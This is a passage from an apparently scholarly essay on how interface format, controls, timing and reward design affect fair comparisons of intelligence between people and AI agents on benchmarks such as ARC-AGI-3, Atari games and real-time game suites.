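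Battleday and colleagues also tested whether the challenge of the games is to discover the rules, as intended. If it is, a model that already knows the rules should have little trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without help and 69 when it received a short description of the rules and the goal, with no advice on strategy. This comparison is stronger evidence of what a test measures than a check on random play, because it separates finding the rules from using them. However, the set is still not a neutral sample of problems. Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard machines found them, so the models' poor results in the top tiers partly reflect the sorting.

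## Observations: showing the same task to different agents

DiG-bench and ARC-AGI-3 both require the player to discover hidden rules, but a DiG-bench player reads a short string of characters and an ARC-AGI-3 player sees a grid of 4,096 coloured cells. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other for reasons unrelated to discovering rules.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) separates the task, which is the abstract problem, from the interface that presents it to a particular agent. In a test meant for every kind of subject, the task has to stay exactly the same while the examiner adapts the interface to each subject. Examiners already do this when they give a blind person an oral test and a deaf person a written one. The wrong interface can hide an ability completely. People assumed Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative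 state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider an interface fair if it neither adds nor hides information about the task. If one version of a test reveals part of the solution and another doesn't, scores on the two versions can't be compared.

Formally, this criterion is a bijection between two representations, meaning that each observation in either one has exactly one counterpart in the other. Suppose an agent π plays well when it sees pictures, and a mapping f turns each picture into a string. Another agent can use the reverse mapping, f⁻¹, to turn each string back into its picture and then do whatever π would do. It will earn the same reward as π, so the best score any agent could reach is the same with both interfaces. The particular agent under test may still score very differently on each.

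Dowe and Hernández-Orallo illustrate this with two interfaces for one exercise, taken from the test in which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with a learning program. One is a raw string of characters and the other is a picture. The information is the same and a computer can easily convert one into the other, but people would typically score much better with the picture. A small maze shows why. Here it is as a string, with A for the player, G for the goal and # for a wall:

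```
########A..#.###.##.##....G########
```

And here it is with a new line after every seventh character:

```
#######
#A..#.#
##.##.#
#....G#
#######
```

In the second version, most people can see that A reaches G by going right once, down twice and right three times. In the first, the cell below any given cell is seven places further along the line, so the reader has to count. Human vision picks out walls and gaps with almost no effort, but only when neighbouring cells appear next to each other. The string may be more convenient for a simple program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare giving people tests made of bit sequences to testing some machines in environments designed for people.

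### Why a one-to-one mapping is not enough

Encryption is also a one-to-one mapping. With a fixed key, it would turn each ARC-AGI-3 frame into a unique scrambled grid, and anyone with the key could recover the original, so the interface would neither add nor remove information. But a good cipher changes the whole pattern when a single cell changes colour, so the player would see no objects or movement.

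An agent that treats each observation as a bare label, such as the table-keeping learner in Legg and Hutter's comparison, would lose nothing, because identical frames still produce identical scrambled grids. But this helps only if frames recur, and a grid of this size has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible frames. The task becomes hopeless for an agent that has to make sense of a screen it has never seen.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that a bijection can be hard to compute and that the mapping therefore needs further constraints. Limiting running time alone would not rule out encryption, because a computer with the key can decipher a frame almost instantly. Finding the key to a 128-bit cipher means searching 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A better limit would resemble Kt-max, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. The deciphering program has to contain the key, so it is at least 128 bits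 long, while a program that starts a new line after every seventh character can be very short.

Even this limit can't be the same for every agent. A program that turns a photograph into a list of objects is far longer than one that undoes a cipher, but people recognise objects without effort because they already have the necessary machinery. The limit should depend on how much an agent would have to add to the abilities it brings to the test, which differs between a person, a language model and a learner that starts from nothing.

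### Scoring each agent at its best

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose to judge each agent by the configuration in which it does best:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim τ→∞ Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

M is the set of tasks and Θ is the set of available configurations. Each configuration θ specifies a resolution (how finely and in what form the signal appears) and time settings, such as how long the agent has to answer. Υ is the score on whatever test the examiner has chosen, which need not be Legg and Hutter's measure, and τ is the testing time. The limit is the long-run score in one configuration, and the maximum is the highest of these scores across configurations. To simplify the problem, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo first assume a fixed medium, such as a screen or a sound channel, and vary only how the examiner uses it.

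Suppose a person scores 20 when shown a task as strings and 80 when shown it as pictures, while a program scores 75 with strings and 10 with pictures. The program would win by 55 points if the test used only strings and lose by 70 if it used only pictures. If each were given the format it scores higher with, the person would win by 80 to 75.

Nobody knows the best configuration for an unfamiliar agent in advance, so the examiner has to search for it. The examiner picks a task, a configuration and a length of time, runs the agent, records the result and uses the record to choose the next combination. After a poor score, the examiner can try an easier task or a different configuration, and after a good one it makes sense to keep the configuration and try a harder task. Animal cognition researchers already work this way, and in the most difficult cases they have needed decades to find a suitable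 set-up.

The search may never find the right configuration, because there are infinitely many and poor scores can't rule out that an untried one would work. The result is therefore a lower bound, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect the method to underestimate intelligence more often than overestimate it. The search can finish if the examiner limits it to a finite set, but the ranking depends on which configurations are in the set.

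The method also favours agents that receive more tuning. The formula uses the same Θ for everyone, but in practice a large company may try hundreds of configurations for its model while a small team tries one. Tuning can raise scores substantially. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the scores of existing language models on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%, although their software does much more than change the display.

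Some of the advantage of tuning would be luck. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 50% in every configuration, and each trial consists of 20 tasks. The best of ten trials would still show a success rate of about 67% on average. The limit in the formula removes this effect because it assumes endless testing. In a real test, the examiner can correct for it by running the best-scoring configuration again on new tasks.

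Finally, a long search can train the agent, so a later configuration may look better only because the agent has practiced on earlier ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that an examiner can avoid this with some artificial agents by resetting them between trials, which isn't possible with people or animals.

### Removing familiar cues from a video game

Researchers can directly measure how much an unfamiliar interface hinders people. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They then redrew the game in several ways but kept its structure, reward and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told anything about the goal.

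| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Filled space, and no two platforms or ladders drawn alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
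| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

The version with misleading pictures comes closest to a simple one-to-one mapping, since it only swaps one picture for another. Monsters look like coins, spikes like ice cream, ladders like fire, and the key and the door like spikes and enemies. People took more than three times as long on this version as on the original.

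The order of the players' actions helps explain the extra time. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players who knew what keys are for could infer part of the plan from the drawings. Whether a drawing of a key adds information depends on what the player already knows, so an examiner can't check the rule against adding information by comparing the two displays alone.

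Players did even worse when they couldn't tell where the objects were or use one ladder to recognise another. A player who had found one object among plain blocks knew what to look for next, but placing decoys everywhere removed that clue.

Dubey and colleagues also tried similar changes on a reinforcement learning program that receives a bonus for exploring. Removing the meanings, the visible objects or the clear empty space made little difference to the number of actions it needed. But when similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional neural network, which processes similar patches of an image in the same way. Even a program that starts with no knowledge of the world can therefore do better with some displays than others because of its design.

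The comparison has some weaknesses. The program couldn't solve the full game, so it played a smaller one, and its averages include only successful runs. Many people gave up on the hardest version, even after Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Since play also stopped after 30 minutes, the average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard that version was.

Familiar pictures can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

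### Text, pictures and symbol grids for language models

Unlike people, many language models have played better from text than from pictures. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *BALROG*, a collection of six existing games. In one condition, the models read descriptions such as "a wall 5 steps ahead". In the other, they also saw a picture of the current state. A model could therefore have kept its text-only score by ignoring the picture.

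When pictures were added, GPT-4o's average progress fell from 32.3% to 22.6%, and Llama 3.2 90B's fell from 27.3% to 21.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose slightly, from 32.6% to 35.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's also seemed to rise, from 21.0% to 25.8%, but one of the six games, TextWorld, has no pictures, so the average with pictures presumably covers only five. Gemini had scored zero in TextWorld because a safety filter blocked it. Leaving out that zero would alone raise its average to 25.2%, nearly all of the gain.

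Those models date from 2024, but the gap did not disappear with the next generation. *VisGym* (2026) redrew four visual puzzles in ASCII, the characters on an ordinary keyboard. GPT-5 did better with ASCII on most of them, and its success rate was often three to four times as high as with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on one puzzle, worse on another and showed no significant change on the other two. In a puzzle about matchstick equations, every model did better with the picture, probably because the ASCII version built its figures out of irregular shapes. In a similar experiment in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of a set of spatial puzzles from text, but 2.8% when it was also given the pictures that human participants had seen.

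These results don't show why models do worse with pictures. *VisGym* attributes GPT-5's low scores mainly to difficulty interpreting the images, since the model could plan well enough from text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models also answer questions less accurately when the text of the question is shown as an image, mainly because they tend to reason less in response to images. A small amount of extra training brought their accuracy up to the level for text or above it. If something similar happens in games, a low score with pictures may partly reflect a habit that developers can train away.

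The choice of text format can also affect performance. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol the survival game Craftax in three forms, each covering the same area of 9 × 11 cells. The first was a grid of symbols with a legend, in which "S" might stand for stone and "≈" for water. The second was the game's ordinary picture. The third was a list of all 99 cells with their coordinates, such as "-3, -1: tree". The model earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the grid, 3.7% with the picture and 0.3% with the list. The two text formats therefore gave the best and worst results, and their scores differed more from each other than the grid's did from the picture's.

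Each figure is an average of only five episodes, and the three displays do not contain exactly the same information. The grid uses one symbol for both grass and path, and a creature's symbol replaces the ground beneath it, while the list keeps these details. However, the grid comes with the player's absolute position, which the list lacks, and the software around the model stored landmarks by row and column. Part of the grid's advantage may therefore have come from including the player's position rather than from its layout.

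Creus Castanyer and colleagues also redrew four of the BALROG games as symbol grids and tested five models on each. Of the 20 average scores, 12 rose, five stayed the same and three fell. The largest gain was in the dungeon game MiniHack, where GPT-6 Astra rose from 65% to 85%, even though the original interface already included a map made of characters. No single display was best for every model and game, which supports Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's idea of searching for the best display for each agent.

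A test that includes agents other than language models needs an even wider range of displays. *Agentick* (Creus Castanyer et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that produces five versions of every state: a character grid, a prose description, structured data, a picture and an array of numbers. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 with the grid and 0.181 with prose, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the performance of a strong program written for the task.

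Creus Castanyer and colleagues acknowledge that the five versions do not carry equal information, since the pictures show the board at an angle and can hide some tiles behind others. The reinforcement learning agents received small greyscale pictures, although one task requires matching keys to doors by colour. If two colours have similar brightness, an agent may be unable to tell them apart in greyscale, and its score would then reflect missing information as well as poor decisions.

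*Lost in the Grid* (2026) matched the versions more carefully. It showed each board both as rows of characters and as a picture in four drawing styles. When the picture had row and column numbers, the text had them too. A difference in scores therefore can't come from information missing from one version.

### Are graphics without words neutral?

ARC-AGI-3 limits its games to "core knowledge" to avoid favouring any culture. Core knowledge is a small set of basic ideas, such as that objects persist and move as wholes, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Leaving out words and symbols makes the games fairer between people from different countries, but doesn't make them neutral between people and machines.

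In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, replacing meaningful pictures with plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to players' average time, while hiding which things were objects added almost six. The ARC-AGI-3 graphics remove the meaningful pictures but still show which things are objects. Babies as young as two months have a primitive notion of objects, according to research that Dubey and colleagues cite, so every adult player has had years of practice at recognizing them. When a software agent reads the frame's numbers row by row, vertically adjacent cells are 64 places apart, as in a much larger version of the maze string.

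The ARC Prize Foundation could answer that this bias is deliberate. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, so human performance is the standard. But it also intends the main challenge to be reasoning, not perception. If a model fails because it misreads the grid, its low score is not evidence of poor reasoning.

Battleday and colleagues looked for this effect by rewriting five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, averaging 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal, at 24 and 23. But in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that leading models scored below 1% on its games.

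The contrast suggests that the display accounted for part of the difficulty, but it can't show how much. Some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relationships that a short string can't reproduce, so rewriting them changed the tasks as well as the interface. The people in this comparison also played from strings, which is probably not the format they play best in.

A display that is unfamiliar to machines can also become familiar to them. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These were the correct colours for those numbers, although the instructions mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the benchmark. The model had apparently learned the code from its training data. Whether a display is neutral between people and machines therefore also depends on when the model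 was trained.

By September 2026, the best systems could handle ARC-AGI-3's coloured grids. OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 99.95%, according to ARC Prize's leaderboard, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 35.00% and Grok 4.7 10.05%. The lower scores could come from trouble reading the grid, working out the rules or both. Testing the same models with a grid of symbols would help separate these causes. However, a legend that named the objects, as Craftax's does, would give away some of what the player is supposed to discover.

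## Actions and time: agents that differ in speed and controls

The interface also carries the agent's actions to the environment. An agent that understands a task can still fail because it can't work the controls or takes too long. Neither problem arises in Legg and Hutter's formalism, because the agent picks an action from a finite list, the environment receives exactly that action, and nothing limits how long the choice takes. The designer of a real test must decide which moves to allow, how precise they must be, what an invalid move does, and how long the agent has to act.

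### What the controls determine

The number of possible actions can vary a thousandfold within one test. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) studied six early games from a preview of ARC-AGI-3. Some used only the four arrow keys, others let the player click any of the 4,096 cells, and two allowed both, for a total of 4,100 actions. A person sees a handful of objects and clicks on those. Rudakov and his co-authors' software similarly divided each frame into patches of a single colour and treated each patch as one target. Limited to 4,000 actions per game, an agent clicking at random completed three levels across the three public games when it chose among cells, and at least seven when it chose among patches.

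The interface also sets how long a move lasts. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) connects language models to commercial games from the 1990s, such as *Doom II*. A model can press a key, send a series of presses or hold a key for a stated time. A plain press lasts a tenth of a second, so a model that never uses the "hold" option needs 20 presses to walk for two seconds. A person completed the first levels of a few games with the same interface and information, as a check that the controls were adequate.

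Agents can also fail because the controls demand precision. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) presents 100 small visual games, each with two sets of controls. In one game, the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys drift and rotate. The full controls require a click on each key, while the simplified ones let the player type the code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna passed 29.8% of the games with full controls and 33.2% with simplified ones, so the controls explain only a few of its failures. However, the games paused while the model was deciding, so it didn't have to hit a moving key.

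An invalid move usually does nothing, but the consequences depend on the game. In ARC-AGI-3, the position stays unchanged. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats invalid output as a decision to wait, and the game continues. In the games of *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), an agent that hasn't answered in time gets a default action. A snake keeps moving in the same direction and may hit a wall, while a cook stands idle and only loses time. *AutoPILOT* (2026) calls games "hostile" if slow thinking leads to failure and "benign" if it only wastes time, as in *Tiny Truck Racing*.

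### Which operations count

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game but not reasoning, calls to other programs or retries inside the model. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that an intelligent system should also economise on data, time, computing power and risk, but made what it calls an "opinionated" decision to use the number of actions as a proxy for all of these. Scoring by action count penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison between people and machines.

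The argument works well for data and risk, because an agent that makes fewer moves sees fewer positions and has fewer chances to lose. It is weaker for time and computing power, because an agent can reduce its number of moves by simulating thousands of alternatives before each one, which uses more of both. The foundation's leaderboard partly makes up for this by showing the cost of each run next to its score.

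The preview instead ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A run could last eight hours at up to ten steps per second, enough for 96,000 steps in each of three private games. An agent built on the language model GPT-4.1 took only about 4,000 steps per game, because it had to query the model before every step.

The program by Rudakov et al. used no language model and had no prior training. It kept a map of the positions it had reached and the actions it had tried, and headed for the nearest untried action. Limited to 4,000 actions per game, it completed 10 private levels, compared with 5 for the GPT-4.1 agent and 6 for random play. In eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 16. Its advantage over the language model therefore didn't depend on speed, though speed increased it. The later ARC-AGI-3 scoring, which compares an agent's number of moves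 with people's, gives almost no credit for a search this long.

### Atari games and memorised sequences

In the 2010s, the standard test for reinforcement learning was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviewed how researchers used it and found that timing details made many results hard to compare.

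One such detail is frame skipping. The games run at about 60 frames per second, but most researchers let the agent choose an action only once every four or five frames and repeat that action in between. This makes learning easier because fewer decisions separate an action from its result. It also means that an agent making a million decisions, at four frames each, plays four million frames. Machado and colleagues recommend counting the skipped frames when measuring practice, because the pace at which an agent acts is part of its design.

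A more serious problem was that the games were deterministic. The console had no source of randomness and every run began in the same state, so the same button presses always produced the same result. An agent could do well by finding a good sequence and replaying it without looking at the screen. To demonstrate this, some of the same researchers wrote a program called the Brute. It records every sequence it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. In an earlier experiment, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

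Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the Brute is simply an agent that achieves a high value in those environments. But testers usually want to know whether an agent can respond to what happens, and the deterministic games couldn't test this.

Under Machado and colleagues' remedy, "sticky actions", there is a 25% chance at every frame that the console repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This delays a new action by an average of a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds. They compared the Brute with two learning methods: DQN, which uses a neural network, and Sarsa(λ), which here used hand-designed features of the screen. Each cell shows the average score without sticky actions and then with them.

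| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute was the best of the three in Asterix and Space Invaders, but with sticky actions it became the worst by far. The learning methods kept most of their scores, although Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score in those two games. Machado and colleagues had hoped not to make the games harder for agents that don't rely on memorised sequences, but they only partly succeeded. In tests with *Dopamine* (2018), a software package for similar experiments, DQN and a stronger successor called Rainbow also usually scored lower with sticky actions. Rainbow still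 scored higher than DQN, so the package turns sticky actions on by default.

Sticky actions differ from a fixed delay because a new action can take effect immediately. In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and dies if it jumps off. An agent that sends "do nothing" just before the character lands on the edge will probably stop it in time. With a fixed delay, the earlier command would keep running and could carry the character over the edge.

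Like the old Atari games, the public ARC-AGI-3 games can be beaten by replaying a recorded sequence of actions. The ARC Prize Foundation showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recordings of people. It therefore tests agents on hidden games. This blocks sequences recorded in advance but, unlike sticky actions, doesn't penalise an agent for relying on a sequence it found during the test.

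### Environments that wait and environments that do not

A turn-based environment, such as an ARC-AGI-3 game, waits for the agent to act. *GameWorld* (2026), a collection of browser games, can also pause real-time games while a model decides. Without the pause, a slower model would face a harder position by the time it moved, so its score would depend on its speed as well as the quality of its decisions.

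A real-time environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish two time limits a test can impose. Working time is how long the agent has to respond, for instance before a predator strikes or a reward disappears. Exposure time is how long the information stays visible. The two limits can favour different subjects. A chimpanzee called Ayumu could remember where the numbers 1 to 9 had appeared on a screen after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to locate even one in that time. If those people could look for longer, their failures would depend more on memory and less on how quickly they see.

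Many AI agents also see less of their environment when they respond slowly. Tang and colleagues' environments provide one screenshot per second, but a model misses any that arrive while it is still writing its answer. A model that takes five seconds per answer never sees four of every five screenshots.

An action can also be out of date by more than the time the model took to answer. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates response latency, the time spent waiting for an answer, from action age, the time between the observation and the action taking effect. In the paper's version of Snake, the game moves forward every 667 milliseconds. In one run, a model chose to turn left, which was safe in the state it had observed, and answered after 824 milliseconds. The snake had already moved down by then, so it turned into an obstacle and died.

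### The fast but dull agent

An examiner who fixes the length of a test has to decide how to treat agents that act at different rates. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first consider a time-out that gives no reward, or takes a random action, when the agent is late, but the right time-out differs between kinds of agent. Adding up all the rewards doesn't work either, because it favours fast but dull agents. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the test lasts 60 seconds. A careful agent that acts every two seconds and earns 0.9 each time collects 27 points. A program that performs 100 actions per second and earns 0.05 on average, slightly better than chance, collects 300.

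Dividing the total reward by the number of actions gives the careful agent 0.9 and the fast one 0.05, but an agent can still inflate its score by acting quickly at random until its average is high and then stopping. Suppose each random action is equally likely to earn 1 or −1, and the agent stops as soon as its total is positive. Half the time, it stops after one action with a perfect average. A sufficiently fast agent can expect a final average of about 0.57 this way, although the expected reward of each action is 0.

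Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's remedy is an average reward with "diminishing history", which ignores more of the agent's latest rewards the longer it has been idle. Only the first n\* rewards count:

n\* = ⌊n × t/τ⌋

Here n is the number of actions completed, t is the time of the last one and τ is the length of the test. The brackets mean rounding down. An agent that performs 30 actions in the first 30 seconds of a 60-second test has n\* = 30 × 30/60 = 15, so only its first 15 rewards count. If these add up to −3 and the next 15 to +9, its average reward over all 30 actions is 0.2, but its score is −0.2. In a 120-second test, only its first seven rewards would count. An agent that stops after one lucky action scores zero, because n\* rounds down to 0.

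The rule works only if the agent can't predict when the test will end. If the agent knows that the test lasts 60 seconds and its first 15 rewards are unusually good, it can act once a second for 30 seconds and then stop, so that only those 15 rewards count. The rule can also penalise an agent that is merely slow. If an agent acts after 20 and 40 seconds and is still considering its third action when the test ends at 60, only one of its two rewards counts.

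Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted to test agents whose natural pace is unknown, so their adaptive test gives the agent a microsecond in the first environment and increases the time by half in each new one. The limit passes one second after 35 environments, which take about three seconds altogether. A person is too slow to act in most of these, but they still count towards the average. Speed therefore matters a great deal in a short test, and less as the test continues.

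### AlphaStar's speed limits

The best-known dispute about speed concerns AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Two players build armies and fight in real time, so a player who can give more commands per second can control more units. An early version of AlphaStar beat two professional players in matches shown in January 2019. DeepMind had limited it to 50 actions in five seconds, but critics objected that it still won through bursts of fast and accurate commands that no person could match.

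In October 2019, DeepMind (2019) presented a new version that had reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league, under tighter restrictions approved by a professional player. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, it could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, with further limits over longer periods. It also had to move a camera around the map and could see only what the camera showed. The research paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adds that network and computing delays slowed its reactions. The paper justified the limits on the grounds that the game was designed around human reaction times, so removing the limits would make it a different game.

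The paper also reported that AlphaStar's peak action rate was well below that of human players. But Rock Paper Shotgun noted that people often waste actions by repeating the same command. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written about the earlier matches, argued that actions per minute were not enough to judge whether play was fair. A comparison would also have to account for how accurately each side uses the mouse, how many of its actions take place in combat, and how it controls the camera. A limit on the rate of action equalises only the rate, so an agent that never misses a click can still get more out of 22 actions than a person can.

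### Language models in real-time games

Language models have the opposite problem. They can take ten seconds or more to choose an action, and the game may have moved on by then. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a "Lite" version of VideoGameBench that pauses while the model chooses. The best models completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of the Lite version, but the higher score is not evidence that pausing helped, because the Lite version covers fewer games. In real time, the best models made measurable progress only in *Kirby's Dream Land*, where they completed 4.8%. That averages to 0.48% over the ten test games and 1.6% over the three that also appear in the Lite version.

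Aggarwal and Welleck made a cleaner comparison by running the same 100 games at different speeds. With high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, passed 9% of them at normal speed, 17% when the game ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when the game paused for each decision. With low effort, it passed 8% at normal speed and 58% with pauses, so extra reasoning helped much more when the game paused for it.

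Response speed doesn't fully explain the model's results. When a game runs 64 times slower, a ten-second response uses only about 0.16 seconds of game time, less time than most people take to react. Yet the model still passed 18 percentage points fewer games at that speed than it did with pauses. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some games remain difficult as long as anything keeps moving.

One of the two researchers played 20 randomly chosen games at normal speed, without having seen them before, and passed nine. This is a tiny sample from one person, but it suggests that the games are hard for people too. The model did much better at normal speed when it was allowed to write programs, passing 31%. In the game with the moving keyboard, its program found the keys in the screenshots and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, without waiting for the model's next response.

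Pausing the game can reverse the ranking of two models. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of permitted actions in about half a second. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of six types of game. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. But the fastest of the 13 models tested, at a quarter of a second per response, scored only 7.42, while the best took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62.

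These results depend partly on the computers that run the models. The same model would do better in real time on a faster server, without making better decisions. To remove this effect, Tang and colleagues also used a clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens a model produces. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models write, and an answer of 640 tokens takes ten seconds on any server. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when they paused, 14% in real time and 30% with the token clock. At this rate, the server explains some of the gap between the paused and real-time results, but most of it remains. The choice of rate matters, since allowing more tokens per second would presumably reduce the gap. The clock also counts a token from a small model the same as one from a large model that needs far more computation.

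People don't always outperform AI agents on timed tasks. In Tang and colleagues' games, people succeeded in 72.0% of attempts, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. But in web tasks such as bidding in an auction, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Tang and colleagues think people needed longer to understand the detailed and unfamiliar instructions.

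### Is speed part of intelligence?

Legg and Hutter considered efficiency important but left it out of their definition of intelligence, and there are good reasons to keep the two separate. Psychologists distinguish tests of speed from tests of what a person can solve, and usually place intelligence tests in the second group. A dull agent would fail to solve many hard problems however long it had. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose illness meant he could communicate only very slowly. A test that lowered his score for the time he needed to produce each word would have underestimated his intelligence.

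Hernández-Orallo and Dowe nevertheless argue that a measure of intelligence can't ignore time altogether, because this would make intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are. With four possible actions, there are about 10²⁴ plans of 40 moves. A program that knew the rules and checked a billion plans per second would need about 38 million years to find the best one. A measure that ignored time would rate this program as highly as an agent that found the same plan in a minute. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also consider an agent more adaptable if it quickly finds a reasonable action and improves on it when it has more time.

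A former semi-professional StarCraft player went further in a comment on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, arguing that being good at the game means working out the right actions very quickly. A beginner needs seconds to decide on a move that a professional sees at once. On this view, a speed limit would remove part of the skill the match is supposed to test.

This argument applies to the time an agent takes to decide, while the Hawking example concerns the time it takes to express a decision. A real-time score combines the two and, for a language model, adds the speed of the server. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that whether time should count depends on the ability being tested. It should count in a test of reactions, but in a test of whether someone can sort numbers, the examiner should look for the time limits under which each subject does best, as in their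 best-configuration formula. General intelligence is harder to classify because it covers both kinds of ability. An examiner can avoid settling the question by publishing results at several speeds, as Aggarwal and Welleck did. Readers interested in careful planning can then look at the paused results, and those who need an agent for a moving world can look at the live ones.

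## Rewards: telling the agent what counts as success

An agent that can see the task clearly, work the controls and take its time may still fail a test because it doesn't know what it is supposed to achieve. The tester uses rewards to show the agent its goal, then adds up the same rewards to get its score.

The same number can serve as the agent's reward and the tester's score, so that the agent aims at exactly what the tester measures. But the two can easily differ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a game in which a correct button press scores 1/2 in the first rewarded round, 1/4 in the next, 1/8 in the one after, and so on. If the player is an ape, they suggest, the examiner can hand over a banana for any positive reward to keep the ape's attention. The first correct press then adds 256 times as much to the score as the ninth, but the ape gets one banana for each. Because the ape has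 no reason to hurry, it may sensibly spend the first few rounds trying out the buttons, and so lose most of the available score.

Testers put up with this problem because rewards avoid worse ones. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent instead, but each agent would then have only one goal. Instructions in words would exclude infants, animals and any machine that doesn't understand language.

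The drawback of a reward-based test, which Legg and Hutter take from research on animals, is that it tests both whether the agent can solve the task and whether it can find out what the task is. Suppose a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. If it is still pressing the wrong buttons after 50 rounds, it may be unable to match buttons to cells, or it may not have noticed that getting a banana depends on where the ball is. A human adult who has been told the rule will be right from the first round, but the two scores can't be compared because only the chimpanzee had to discover the rule.

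### Discounting and the planning horizon

The discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, also sets how far ahead it pays an agent to plan. An agent that earns 1 in every round forever has a discounted total of

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, 1/(1 − γ) is 20, so an endless stream of equal rewards is worth the same as 20 undiscounted ones. With γ = 0.99, it is 100. Legg and Hutter call this value the agent's effective horizon, beyond which planning brings little benefit. The horizon is not a sharp cutoff. With γ = 0.95, an agent offered 1 point now or 3 points later should wait if the delay is 20 rounds, because the 3 points are worth about 1.08, but not if it is 30 rounds, because they are worth only 0.64.

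Any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter note that looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They considered a discount with no fixed horizon, which weights the reward in round i by 1/i². In round k, about half of the remaining weight falls in the next k rounds, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. They found this appealing because people rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived.

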